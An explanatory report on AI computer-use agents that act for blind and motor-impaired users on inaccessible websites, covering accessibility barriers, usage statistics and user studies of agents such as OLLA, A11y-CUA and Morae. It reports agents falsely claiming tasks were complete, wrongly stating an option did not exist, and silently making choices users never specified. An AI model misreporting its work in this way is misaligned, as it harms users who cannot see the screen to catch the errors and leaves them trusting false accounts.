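# AI agents acting for disabled users on inaccessible websites and services

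## Why disabled people hand web tasks to software

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer by reading the screen or the structure of a page, then clicking, typing and scrolling. The user states a goal, such as buying a train ticket, in ordinary words, and the agent works through the website step by step. Many people use agents for convenience, but some blind people and some people with limited hand movement have a stronger reason, because parts of many websites do not work with the tools they use to operate a computer.

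Assistive technology includes screen readers, voice control, switch access and magnifiers, according to Chromium's *Accessibility Overview*, a guide for developers of the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. Disabled people have long turned to relatives, paid helpers and strangers where these tools fail, and AI agents now do some of that work.

### Using a page without a mouse

A screen reader turns the contents of the screen into speech or braille, and its user works from the keyboard. The user hears a page one item at a time instead of taking in the layout at a glance, as sighted people do. In a call that Lamb recounts in *Native Speakers* (2026), a blind IT professional said, "It's all linear. Line by line, character by character." Common screen readers have shortcut keys that jump to the next heading, button or form field, and they read out what each item is, for example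 "Email address, edit box, required".

Some people who can see the screen but cannot control a mouse use only the keyboard. Others use a switch, which may be a large button, a tube to sip and puff on, or a sensor that detects head movement. With a single switch, the software highlights groups of controls in turn. The user activates the switch when the right group is highlighted, and the software then highlights each control in that group. A user who misses the right moment has to wait for the highlight to come round again. With voice control, the user says "click Place order", and the software looks for a control with that name. If it finds none, the user can display numbers over the controls, or a grid that narrows down to one point on the screen.

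All of this depends on the accessibility tree, a structured description of the page that the browser derives from the page's code. Each heading, link, field and button has an entry with a name, a role ("button") and a state ("ticked"). A standard HTML button labelled "Place order" gets a correct entry automatically. If the developer instead makes a picture of a shopping basket clickable, its entry may have no name or may not identify it as a button. The developer can supply the missing information by adding attributes known as ARIA. Password managers and other automation software use the same accessibility interfaces, according to Chromium. AI agents increasingly use them too, which is the subject of *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web* (Flanagan, 2026).

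### Three obstacles on one checkout page

At an online grocer's checkout, the button that places the order might be a picture of a basket with no text label for screen readers. The customer may have to set the delivery time by dragging a slider, and the shop may hold that delivery slot for only ten minutes.

When a shopping basket icon has no label, a screen reader reads out only "button", and a blind customer faced with several such icons has to guess. *Barriers to Digital Inclusion 2* (Silverman, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2024) reports that one participant in a diary study for the American Foundation for the Blind, a US non-profit, did this on a bus company's website, pressing unlabelled buttons one at a time and going back a page after each wrong one. On a checkout page, a wrong guess may cost money. A voice user can see the basket but can't select it by name, so has to use its number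 instead. A switch user can often select it without trouble, but the highlight may skip it if the code also fails to mark it as a control.

To use a slider, a customer must press it, hold it, move it and release it at the right spot. A blind customer cannot see that spot, someone with a tremor may let go too early, and keyboard and switch users cannot use the slider if it ignores the arrow keys. Controls can also fail in less visible ways. *Arboretum and Arbility* (Oney, Lundgard and colleagues, 2018) describes a restaurant's calendar that keyboard users could not reach and that reacted only to a mouse button being pressed down, a signal that not every screen reader sends.

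The ten-minute hold can run out before a customer finishes, even if every label is correct. A volunteer who refurbishes computers for disabled people, commenting on WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility*, mentions users who need 10 to 15 seconds to move the pointer and click. At 15 seconds each, forty clicks take ten minutes. The volunteer was complaining about cookie pop-ups, which add at least one such click on almost every new site.

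The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the standard that most accessibility laws refer to, cover all three of these faults. They come from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the web's technical standards. WCAG requires that controls have names that software can read, that users can turn off or extend most time limits, and, since version 2.2, that there be an alternative to dragging. There are exceptions, such as the closing time of an auction.

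### How common the barriers are

The largest regular count of web accessibility errors comes from WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, which runs an automated checker over the home pages of the million most popular websites every year. WebAIM (2025) found failures to meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) on 94.8% of them, down from 95.9% in 2024. The share rose back to 95.9% in 2026, according to a passage from WebAIM's new report reproduced in Accesibilidad en la Web's *Resultados del estudio The WebAIM Million 2026* (2026). The average number of errors per page fell from 56.8 in 2024 to 51 in 2025, then rose to 56.1 in 2026.

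The yearly figures in *This still not for everyone* start at 97.8% in 2019, so the 2026 reversal undid one year's gain. Gullo (2026) overstates the loss in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It* when he writes that the reversal wiped out six years of progress. He also reports a suspicion among practitioners that AI-written pages are to blame, which is plausible, but he offers no measurement that separates those pages from the rest.

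Unlabeled form fields and empty buttons are a better guide than the headline percentage to the trouble that a customer who listens to the page will have at checkout. In 2025, 48.2% of home pages had at least one form field without a label, and 29.6% had an empty button. The most common failure was low-contrast text, on 79.1% of home pages, which is hard on people with low vision but doesn't affect someone who listens to the page. Shops did worst of any category, with an average of 71.2 errors per home page. Retail Focus reports that they still averaged 71 in 2026, so that year's deterioration was in other categories.

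In other ways the scan understates the problem. It covers home pages, but people pay and sign documents on pages deeper in the site. An automated checker can detect that a button has no name, but it cannot reliably detect that the name is wrong, that a slider doesn't work with a keyboard, or that a ten-minute time limit is too short. Gullo estimates that automated tools catch roughly half of problems at best, and cites a benchmark in which the best scanner found about 40%. WebAIM itself warns that a page with no detected errors may still be inaccessible.

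Some accessibility gaps come from missing information rather than coding errors. Watson (2025), in *Accessibility and the agentic web*, describes shopping for clothes as a blind person and finding a jumper whose entire description was long sleeves, knitted, crew neck, black, cotton. The description omitted the jumper's length and whether it was ribbed or plain. Watson learned only later, from a different service, that it was a men's jumper.

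The American Foundation for the Blind's *Access Barriers in Websites and Mobile Apps* reports the results of a 2022 survey of 398 people who were blind, deafblind or had low vision. Of those who shopped on websites, 86% had met barriers in the past year, and 28% met them at least half the time. The most frequent complaint was unlabelled items, especially buttons and links. One respondent wrote of apps that "it's often just one small feature that stops the entire process".

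The diary study followed up with 20 people, who filled in a diary each evening for ten days in late 2023. Each week they met about 12 barriers and lost 2.4 hours to them. They met a barrier on 27% of the occasions when they shopped online. (The 86% in the earlier survey is the share of people who met one at least once in a year.) Participants got past 47% of the barriers on their own, and in 20% of cases they never finished the task.

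The ten-day study was small, with twenty participants who all used websites and apps daily, and it ran around Thanksgiving, when Americans shop more than usual. Neither study set out to recruit people with motor impairments. Evidence on how often websites stop people who use switches or voice control is much more limited, and the volunteer's figure of 10 to 15 seconds is anecdotal.

### Help from other people

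When a website doesn't work for blind people, they often ask someone who can see it for help. Of the 355 people who told the American Foundation for the Blind how they cope with inaccessible websites, 60% had got help in person from a sighted person and 31% had used a visual interpreting service, in which a remote worker describes what the user's camera or screen shows. Forty-four percent had taken their business elsewhere.

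Help from family and bystanders is free, but it takes their time and can expose private information. In the diaries, helpers spent an average of 12 minutes on each barrier, and in about a quarter of the accounts participants wrote of relying too much on the people around them. Silverman and colleagues describe a patient who could not use the check-in tablet at her doctor's office. She had to give the receptionist her date of birth and answer questions about her mental health within earshot of other patients, who typed their own answers in private. Other participants had to say a banking PIN aloud. Help is also not always available. A blind father could not sign the digital waiver at a trampoline park, and the staff said they were too busy to help. He had already told his daughter they could not play when a stranger stepped in.

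Users who pay an interpreter don't have to ask anyone for a favour. Paid interpreters came up in only six of the diaries' barrier descriptions, too few to say much about typical prices, and averaged 10 minutes and $10 each time. They also make mistakes, and one worked through a bus company's website so slowly that the fare expired and the participant paid a higher one.

Arbility, a browser that Oney and colleagues built in 2018, was meant to let blind users get help without giving up control. A user who got stuck could open the current page to crowd workers, who take small paid jobs online. The worker saw a copy of the page, with passwords already entered, and could chat with the user. When the worker clicked something on the copy, the user received a description of the proposed action and could accept it, reject it, move the screen reader to the relevant element, or ask for a better label.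 Arbility carried out the action on the real page only if the user accepted it, and it stored accepted actions so that the user could repeat them later without help.

Nine blind people tried the software on three real web pages. One page showed a calorie figure inside a graphic, another hid a video's credits behind a "Show more" control that needed a mouse, and the third, a restaurant menu, marked spicy dishes only by colouring them red. The figures for people working alone come from an earlier study with other participants.

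| Task | Blind user alone | Sighted user alone | Blind user with Arbility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie page | 0% correct | 100%, 62 seconds | 100%, 418 seconds |
| Video page | 63%, 108 seconds | 90%, 93 seconds | 89%, 240 seconds |
| Restaurant menu | 14%, 133 seconds | 86%, 82 seconds | 89%, 304 seconds |

Accuracy rose to about the level of sighted people, but users had to wait several minutes. The workers earned 50 cents to a dollar for a task of about five minutes. With only nine users, the percentages are rough (89% is eight people), and nobody bought or signed anything. The lukewarm reception may be the more interesting result. Asked whether they would use a shared browser often, participants averaged 3.89 on a scale of 1 to 7. Four of the nine had privacy concerns, one of them because the most troublesome sites tend to be the ones people least want to share. Three worried that developers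 would stop working on accessibility if someone else always dealt with the problems.

### Agents and the products in use

AI first helped disabled people with web tasks by describing images. Be My AI, a service from 2023, answers questions about a photograph, including a photograph of a screen, and Watson's screen reader can send a product image to ChatGPT or Claude for a description. With these tools the user still has to operate the page, while an agent can also operate it for them. An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in computer-use agent, which works in the same window and usually in the accounts where the user is already logged in.

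The products change quickly. OpenAI launched an agentic browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025 and nine months later announced that it would shut it down on 9 August 2026, according to Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026). The agent remained available in the ChatGPT app and a Chrome extension, according to Darth Sahara's *OpenAI закрыла браузер Atlas, но перенесла ИИ-функции ChatGPT в Chrome* (2026). InternetUA's *ChatGPT Atlas закрили, але є 5 ШІ-браузерів, які можуть його замінити* (2026) lists five alternatives: Perplexity's Comet, Opera Neon, The Browser Company's Dia, Microsoft Edge with its AI panel, and Chrome. Google was testing a mode in Chrome that lets its Gemini model control tabs, and users can also add extensions for ChatGPT or Claude. The browsers differ in how much they do unaided. Dia and Edge are geared more towards summarising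 and drafting, while Opera designed Neon around agents. Other agents, such as Claude Cowork and OpenClaw, are not tied to a browser.

These agents are products for the general public, and a blind user first has to be able to operate them. Double Tap's *ChatGPT Atlas Accessibility*, an episode of a programme for blind technology users, gave Atlas one out of ten for screen-reader access, citing unlabelled buttons and a set-up process that screen-reader users could not complete. It suggested Comet instead. In *Accessible AI agent*, a thread that Shah (2026) started on a mailing list for users of the NVDA screen reader, a student asked which agents were both capable and usable. One reply described a short, discouraging evening with a Google tool.

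A few developers have started from blind users' needs. The shopping service Innosearch has an agent, CoBrowse, that searches, filters and fills a basket by voice or text. When Watson tried it in 2025, it left the checkout to the customer. In an invitation to testers on AppleVis, a community site for blind users of Apple devices, CoBrowse's developers explain that it runs only on websites that install it. This keeps it away from the rest of the user's computer, but it also prevents it from helping on sites whose owners have never thought about accessibility. The developers recommend it to people who rely on voice for some or all of their computer use, so of these products it comes closest to serving people with motor impairments. Screen Agent (San and Vazquez, 2026) is a student prototype of a voice-first browser extension that uses local AI and does not depend on whether a site was built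 to be accessible.

Legato, a Mac browser, instead repairs the page. It names unlabelled buttons and corrects the focus order before Apple's screen reader, VoiceOver, reads the page. Its developer, Liesniak, asked for blind testers because sighted people had done almost all the testing so far (*I built a Mac browser that repairs pages for VoiceOver*, 2026). Where a repair works, the user can operate the page without delegating the task.

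An agent is available at midnight, when a relative or an interpreter may not be, and lets the user get help in a waiting room without being overheard. But privacy and expense remain concerns. Unless the model runs on the user's own machine, the contents of the page go to an AI company instead of a stranger. Users pay for subscriptions or usage instead of an interpreter's fee, and blind users in the call that Lamb describes were already finding the tools less affordable. Reliability is also a problem. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ashok (2026) tested an agent with five models on commands from eight blind users of desktop programs, and it succeeded 52.5% of the time with the best model.

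## How an agent operates a web page, and how often it succeeds

A computer-use agent works in a loop. Its software captures the state of the screen and sends it to an AI model along with the user's instruction. The model returns an action, such as a click on a button. The software carries out the action, and the loop starts again with the changed screen. Most of the failures researchers have recorded happen at an identifiable step of this loop.

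### From instruction to click

A customer might ask an agent to reorder last week's groceries for delivery on Friday after six. The agent has to get the items, day and time right over perhaps forty clicks. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software resends the request each time with a record of the latest steps.

The agent then observes the page by taking a screenshot, reading the page's code, reading the accessibility tree, or combining these methods. OLLA, the prototype for blind users that Kodandaram, Ashok and colleagues tested in *Are We There Yet?*, captures a screenshot and the Windows version of the accessibility tree at every step. On websites, either the code or the tree may be incomplete, because many pages load content only after the visitor scrolls down or opens a menu. For example, the evening delivery slots may not be in the code until someone clicks "Friday".

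The model then chooses an action. In OLLA, it returns a short reason and a structured record of the action type, the control's name, role and screen position, and any text to type. Separate software then carries out the action. It can move the pointer to that position and click, or trigger the control directly through the interface that screen readers use. Direct triggering doesn't depend on an accurate screen position, but it works only if the accessibility tree lists the control and the control accepts the command.

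Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) criticize many agents for clicking without checking the result. *TACTILE*, their software layer for desktop agents, makes checking a separate step before the agent goes on. After each action that should change something, the agent captures the screen again and looks for evidence of the change, such as a ticked box, a closed dialog or a new item in a list. If it finds only weak evidence, it records that instead of counting the action as confirmed.

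The loop ends when the model returns a message that the task is complete or when the agent reaches its step limit. That message comes from the same model that chose the actions, and it can be wrong in the same way.

### Why a missing label can stop an agent too

A screen reader can identify the grocer's unlabelled basket icon only as "button". A model that receives a screenshot can work out from the icon's shape and colour, and the total printed beside it, that the button probably places the order. The model can then return the icon's position, and the software clicks there. In principle, the same method works for a delivery slider that doesn't respond to the keyboard, since the software can drag it with the mouse.

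Screenshots omit some information, however. In Liu and colleagues' example, a screenshot shows the word "Send" but usually not whether the word belongs to a button, whether that button is active, or what should change after a click. The model also has to turn what it recognises into exact coordinates, and it sometimes gets them wrong. Low contrast, the most common fault in WebAIM's scan, also makes it harder for software to read text from images, so it can mislead an agent even if the customer only listens to the page.

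The accessibility tree supplies much of what the screenshot lacks. An entry such as "Place order, button, enabled" gives the agent a name to match against the instruction, a state to check and often a way to press the button without locating it on the screen. But if a control has no label, an agent that reads only page structure has to guess, like the blind bus passenger in the diary study. If the code doesn't mark a clickable picture as a control, the agent may find no usable entry for it. Trees also get large. When an agent scheduling a meeting in Zoom opened the date picker, the tree grew to 468 elements. Software has to filter a list that long before passing it to the model, and the filter can remove a control that the task needs.

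Many agents therefore combine the two. TACTILE uses accessibility data first, then text recognised in the screenshot, then the image itself for whatever remains. Liu and colleagues added it to OpenAI's Codex agent and gave the agent tasks in Mac programs, with a limit of 100 steps.

| Tasks completed | Codex alone | Codex with TACTILE |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Programs with useful accessibility data | 45.2% | 55.3% |
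| Programs with missing or unreliable data | 27.8% | 33.3% |

Codex did worse on poorly described programs with or without the extra layer. Some of that gap may come from the tasks, because drawing areas and media timelines are hard to operate and also tend to have poor accessibility data. Three other agents also improved on a smaller set of tasks, but Liu and colleagues counted the best result from several settings, which exaggerates the new tool's benefit.

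AudioEye, an accessibility vendor, ran the most direct test on websites, with 1,560 task attempts on six sites, according to *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026). On the site with the most accessibility problems, agents completed 31% of tasks before the problems were fixed and 96% afterwards. Comparing a site with a repaired version of itself is a good way to isolate the effect of the faults, but AudioEye has a commercial interest in the result, and these figures describe only the worst of the six sites. If the pattern holds more widely, agents are least reliable on the sites where disabled customers most need them.

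### Three weeks with eight blind users

Most existing agents are designed for users who can watch the screen, so OLLA adds sound feedback after every action and a keyboard shortcut that works from any program. Kodandaram and colleagues recruited eight blind screen-reader users, aged 24 to 68, to use OLLA on their own Windows computers for three weeks, and encouraged them to give it at least ten commands a day. The participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, most often Word and Excel.

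The agent ran on GPT-5 during those three weeks. The researchers later repeated every command with four other models, restarting the program each time. Four people worked out the shortest correct way to do each task by hand and then judged the attempts.

| Model | Completed | Partly completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% |
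| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| UI-TARS | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

GPT-5's lead over Claude is too small to be statistically significant. The middle column matters more to a blind user, because a partly completed task leaves them with a half-changed document and the job of finding out where the agent stopped. In those tasks, GPT-5 had completed 68% of the necessary steps on average. By the researchers' counts, it completed about 65% of commands in Calculator, 44% in Excel and 35% in OneNote. It did best on commands that needed only a single visible control, such as changing a font.

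The records show what went wrong in GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful attempts. One attempt can have several faults, so the shares don't add up to 100%.

| Fault | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used a control that wasn't there | Looked for password protection under the wrong tab in Word | 24.6% |
| Missed a control behind a menu or dialog | Could set narrow margins but not custom ones | 21.4% |
| Followed a familiar procedure that didn't fit | Looked for the comment button where Microsoft's instructions put it, though it was elsewhere | 17.1% |
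| Chose a common default | Picked "Normal" margins when the user had given measurements | 11.4% |
| Lost track of the earlier state | Made a new spreadsheet tab, then couldn't find the previous one | 10.2% |
| Did half of a task that spanned two programs | Copied a chart in Excel but never pasted it into Word | 7.4% |
| Got an exact specification wrong | Wrote an incomplete formula for an average | 5.9% |
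| Dropped one of the user's conditions | Changed the font but not its size | 20.6% of partly completed attempts |
| Stopped too early or didn't stop | Kept adding sheets to a workbook | 17.6% of partly completed attempts |

Several of these errors could also happen on a checkout page. An agent that drops a condition might choose Friday but miss "after six". One that settles for a default might accept the delivery slot the shop had preselected.

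In one of the attempts to set custom margins, the agent wrongly reported that Word had no such option. A sighted user might spot the menu entry while the agent was working, but a blind user who receives only the agent's report has little reason to doubt it. In another attempt, the agent was asked to save a file as a PDF. It opened the export screen and selected PDF but never pressed the final "Save".

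OLLA's results do not apply directly to shopping or banking. The study covered desktop programs and no web applications, and some participants kept banking, passwords and personal documents away from the agent. Some also stopped using it for whole types of task after repeated failures. The 52.5% success rate therefore covers only the tasks people were still willing to give the agent, and the rate for everything they might have wanted it to do could well be lower.

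The participants did not always want to hand over a complete task. One said, "I may not want it to do the whole task for me." They also asked for help when they were stuck, such as a description of the options in an unfamiliar dialog, and for explanations that would let them do the task themselves next time. They wanted the agent to ask before important clicks.

### Working with only a keyboard or a magnified screen

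Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, gave people and agents the same 60 tasks on Windows. The tasks included finding a ten-inch frying pan on Walmart's website and adding it to the basket, drawing a chart in Excel, and moving recordings between programs. Eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people each did all 60. The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tasks under three conditions. By default the agent had a mouse, a keyboard and a view of the whole screen. In the second condition it had no mouse. In the third it had the mouse but saw only part of the screen, magnified to 150%.

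| | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted participants | 99.1% | 92 seconds |
| Blind and low-vision participants | 84.6% | 211 seconds |
| Claude, default | 78.3% | 325 seconds |
| Claude, keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 seconds |
| Claude, magnified screen | 28.3% | 1,072 seconds |

The researchers allowed Claude 50 steps in the default condition and 100 in the other two, so the lower scores did not come from a tighter step limit. Qwen3-VL, a model that anyone can download, completed 20% of the tasks in the default condition and none in the other two. On the magnified screen, it kept returning positions for the full screen, so its clicks landed in the wrong place.

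The last two rows of the table measure whether an agent can work the way blind and low-vision users do, not the success rate those users can expect when an agent acts for them. An agent placing an order for a customer can use a mouse and view the whole page even if the customer can't, so the default figure is the relevant one. The keyboard and magnifier figures matter if the agent is meant to demonstrate a task that the user will later repeat, share the work with a user who takes over halfway, or test a website for accessibility. Even then, the keyboard-only condition only loosely imitates screen-reader use, because the agent still received pictures of the whole screen while the screen reader was running.

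The 28.3% for the magnified screen is also uncertain. It corresponds to 17 tasks, but in their breakdown by category, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues credit the magnified agent with only one web task and one task that spanned several programs. The two counts conflict, but the agent did badly by either.

The participants' recordings help explain why the keyboard was so hard for Claude. Tab and arrow keys made up 72% of the blind participants' keystrokes. These participants waited for the screen reader to finish, checked which window was active, and often repeated an action to make sure it had worked. When something went wrong, they usually corrected the last step and carried on, whereas Claude tended to restart the whole sequence. After a dialog opened, Claude also often kept typing into the wrong window.

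In every condition, Claude sometimes completed all the intermediate steps but left out the last one, such as pressing "Save" or "Apply". OLLA did the same with the PDF. On a shopping site, an agent that made this mistake would fill the basket but not place the order. The two studies used different software and models, so this is probably a general weakness of agents from this period.

Even the default agent was slower than the blind participants and somewhat less reliable, but the choice of tasks favoured the participants. The researchers made sure that each task could be done with a keyboard alone, which left out the broken pages where a blind person most needs help. One task, recording part of the screen, suggests how such pages would change the comparison. All eight sighted people managed it by dragging with the mouse, but none of the blind and low-vision participants finished it, because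 the keyboard method relied on complicated shortcuts that they didn't know. The agent's slowness is a smaller objection to delegating, since a user can do something else while the agent works, unless it needs watching.

On web tasks alone, Claude completed ten of twelve (83.3%) in its default setup, while blind and low-vision participants scored 92.7%. With only a keyboard, Claude completed six. It rarely dragged anything, so it may have trouble with the delivery slider. Tasks took the default agent 325 seconds on average and the keyboard-only agent 651. If a checkout took as long, only the default agent would finish within the ten-minute hold on the delivery slot.

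Running Claude on all 60 tasks in all three conditions cost about $3,060, or $17 per attempt. Paid visual interpreters in the American Foundation for the Blind's diary study cost an average of $10 per barrier. This comparison shows only that agents were not necessarily cheaper, because AI prices change quickly and subscribers don't pay by the attempt.

### Browsing and shopping by conversation

*Wizard-of-Oz evaluation of speech-driven web browsing interface for people with vision impairments* describes a 2014 study in which 24 blind people used a "speech interface" operated by a hidden person with a screen reader. Participants could say anything from "click the search button" to "buy this product". They took 231 seconds on average by voice and 358 seconds by keyboard. Because the hidden person stood in for an ideal agent, the saving of about a third is a rough guide to how much time delegation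 might save once agents stop making mistakes.

A larger trial used working software. *Conversational AI for Digital Accessibility* (Esposito, Lanzilotti and colleagues, 2026) compared conversational browsing with screen readers among 30 blind and low-vision people. According to A11y explained, participants had better task success and a better experience with the conversational system. *Participatory Design for Creating Conversational Agents to Improve Web Accessibility* (Costabile, Lanzilotti and colleagues, 2024) set out the plan for what appears to be the same study. Each participant would use a screen reader and a program called ConWeb in random order, so that practice on one would not systematically favour the other. ConWeb reads a page's code, organises its contents into a tree and lets the user move around it by conversation.

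The planned tasks were all on the website of the Italian city of Bari. Participants had to find out how to book an appointment, which services people visited most, how to request an electronic identity card, and how to pay the waste tax. They did not have to book the appointment or pay the tax. A good result is therefore evidence that conversation helps people find information on a complicated public website, but little evidence that it helps them fill in the forms that follow. Mistakes in those forms have consequences, and because ConWeb relies on the page's code, missing labels could again cause problems.

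Shopping is closer to the tasks people want to hand over. In *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 Korean adults who were blind or had severe low vision shop on Naver, a large Korean site, with OpenAI's Operator. All had lost their sight after birth. Operator did the browsing, but a researcher simulated the spoken part by typing in what each participant said, which removed the errors speech recognition would have made.

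The participants used the agent to learn things that a screen reader could not get from the page, such as what a garment looked like, what "melange gray" meant, and which colours went together. All 12 asked for popular products and summaries of reviews. They could comfortably keep up to three products in mind at a time, and they wanted the name, price and rating first. The agent would help with a purchase like Watson's jumper, which had a five-word description, because a model that can examine the photograph can say whether the knit is ribbed. But the shopper cannot independently check the answer, which worried participants.

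Shin and colleagues did not count how often Operator succeeded, and the sessions stopped before payment. Their study is good evidence of what blind shoppers would ask an agent to do, but it does not show how many would end up with the right item. Some studies of commercial agentic browsers are even smaller. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (2026) follows one low-vision engineer using Comet by voice.

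### Will better models fix this?

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the usual agent is built on the assumptions that users can check its work at a glance, that mistakes are visible and easy to undo, and that the user and the agent see the same thing. Blind users often can't rely on any of these. As a result, the agent may act on wrong information without giving any sign of it, or confidently invent something to fill a gap in the evidence. It may make a risky decision without asking, or ask needless questions about a safe one. It may also talk so much that the user can't pick out what matters.

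Hu and colleagues base this on 778 cases of assistance to blind and low-vision people. They took the cases from descriptions of tasks in 417 publications from 2012 to 2025 rather than observing them, although the conference abstract of *Position* calls them "real-world". The collection therefore shows what researchers have worked on, which is a reasonable but imperfect guide to what blind people need. Only 100 of the cases concern websites, email, apps and other interactive documents. Many of the rest are about walking safely, recognising objects or reading printed text. The researchers didn't run an agent on the 778 tasks, so the collection can't show how often one fails.

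Hu and colleagues argue that an agent can perform well across many tasks and still be unreliable for people who cannot detect its errors, and that a more confident and independent agent can be worse for them. They are answering an objection they raise themselves, that more capable models will make fewer mistakes of every kind.

OLLA's records partly support each side. Most of the faults in the table are ordinary errors of competence. A better model would find the custom-margin dialog and remember the font size, and blind users would benefit as much as anyone. The false report that the option did not exist is closer to what Hu and colleagues have in mind. A better model would make fewer false reports, but users would be no better able to catch those that remained. Rarer errors may even be harder to catch, because people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

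### People who cannot use a mouse

The user studies described so far recruited people because they were blind or had low vision, so they offer very little evidence about people who use switches, voice control, eye gaze or a brain–computer interface. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues mention an earlier dataset of mouse and touchscreen movements from more than 700 people of varied ages and motor abilities, but it covers only pointing, dragging, crossing and steering, not whole tasks such as making a purchase.

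A switch user who can see the screen can check an agent's choice of delivery slot by looking at it, so errors like the custom-margin one are presumably easier to notice. Correcting them could still be slow. At the 10 to 15 seconds per click described by the computer refurbisher in the previous section, ten clicks to undo a mistake would take around two minutes. If an agent completes two-thirds of a task and then stops in an unfamiliar place, it could take such a user more time than it saves.

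The keyboard-only condition in *A11y-CUA* should not be treated as a test of how agents work for people with motor impairments. Claude could type whole commands and long addresses without physical effort, while someone using a single switch has to wait for the highlight to reach each letter. Shin and colleagues' shopping study didn't test spoken instructions from people with motor impairments either, and its human typist avoided speech recognition errors, which could be a serious problem for people whose disability also affects their speech.

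### What newer models change

The OLLA study used a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025, and Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both companies sell more capable models in late 2026, so current agents probably succeed more often than the ones in these studies, though the studies don't show how much more often.

General benchmarks are of limited help here. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% in 2025 on OSWorld, a widely used test of computer-use agents, with a limit of 100 steps. Liu and colleagues' mid-2026 result of 50% for Codex with TACTILE is not directly comparable, because it comes from different tasks on a different operating system. The gap is wider between two studies with blind users: Sonnet 4.6 completed 48.5% of the commands in the OLLA study, while the older Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.3% of the tasks in *A11y-CUA*.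 The newer model scored lower because it faced commands that people had phrased themselves in the middle of their work, and because it had to act through different software. The choice of tasks can evidently change a score more than a new generation of models does.

A high score on a general benchmark is a good sign for disabled users, because everyone benefits from an agent that can find hidden controls and remember instructions. But it doesn't make up for a product description that the shop never wrote, or mean that people will be willing to share a bank password. Even an agent that got 95% of orders right would get two or three weekly grocery orders wrong a year. How much that matters depends on whether the customer can notice the mistake before paying.

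## Following an agent without seeing the screen

An agent that makes mistakes can still be useful to someone who watches it and steps in when it goes wrong. The products make this easy for sighted people. While the agent in Perplexity's Comet is in control, a coloured animation surrounds the page, and the agent's clicks and scrolls appear as they happen. OpenAI's Operator ran a browser on a remote computer and showed it live beside a chat window with short text updates. A sighted customer could glance at either display, notice the wrong milk going into the basket, and take over.

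A coloured frame contains nothing for a screen reader to read out, and a video of a remote browser has no headings or buttons to move between. Operator's blind users could not run their own screen reader on the page shown in the video, because it was open on another computer. Comet's pages are open on the user's own machine, but the screen reader may be reading one part of the page while the agent changes another. Website developers can mark parts of a page so that screen readers announce changes there. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) points out that this works only if developers do it correctly, and that browsers and screen readers handle it differently. The sites that people hand to agents are probably among the least likely to have this marking done correctly.

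Screen-reader users can read an agent's text updates and step-by-step logs, but these are the agent's own account of its work and can be wrong. Taking over from the agent is also harder for them. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues observe that agents point and click much as sighted people do, so a sighted user can easily continue from where the agent stopped, while a keyboard user must first find that point on the page.

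People who can see but have limited hand movement can use the live view. Their difficulty is more likely to be reaching the stop button in time.

### A week of commands from four people

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave an agent to four people who were blind or had low vision and recorded a week of everyday use. The participants were an accountant, a teacher, a software engineer and a school administrator, and none had used an agent before. They typed commands to TaxyAI, an open-source browser extension that ran on GPT-4 by default and listed its steps in a numbered history. The researchers had instructed the agent to check with the user before completing the riskiest actions, such as placing an order.

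The four gave it 638 commands. Two annotators then went through the screenshots and logs to see whether the agent's reports were true.

| Outcome | Commands |
|---|---|
| Greeting or compliment, with no task | 22 |
| Question about what a website could do | 12 |
| Impossible request, such as booking a hotel on a shop's website | 28 |
| Agent did not finish | 92 |
| Agent reported completion, and was right | 189 |
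| Agent reported completion, but had failed | 113 |
| Agent reported completion, but had made choices the user had not specified | 182 |

Of the 484 tasks the agent reported complete, 39% were done correctly. The 113 failures were plain mistakes, such as adding the "cheapest" item to the basket without sorting the products by price.

The 182 are harder to judge. In 107 of them, the command left something out, and the agent left the field empty or accepted whatever the website had filled in. Someone who named two airports but no date could end up with the site's default date, ticket type and class. In the other 75, several options fitted the command equally well and the agent picked one. Peng and colleagues count all 182 as inaccurate completions, which is strict, since some of the defaults were presumably what the person wanted. But the users had no chance to object. Interviews afterwards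 showed that in 95% of the ambiguous cases they had not known there was a choice. One user said they would not have known about the choices without the interview.

The 95% should be read as "nearly always", because the interviews covered twelve ambiguous tasks, three per participant, and no whole number out of twelve comes to 95%.

The participants also compared the agent with a screen reader alone, on six tasks each. With the agent they completed 40% of the tasks and took 42 seconds on average, compared with 25% and 217 seconds with the screen reader alone. The difference in speed is large enough to take seriously, but the difference in completion is about four tasks out of 24. Both completion rates are also far below those of the blind and low-vision people in *A11y-CUA*, who completed more than 80% of their tasks. *A11y-CUA* used tasks that a keyboard user could do, whereas these were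 tasks that people had wanted to hand over, and half of them were ambiguous.

Despite the agent's record, all four thought it was better than using a screen reader alone. They asked for sounds or text while it worked, an explicit confirmation at the end, and a list of details still to be decided. They also wanted instructions for doing the task by hand when the agent could not complete it.

### How Morae decides when to ask

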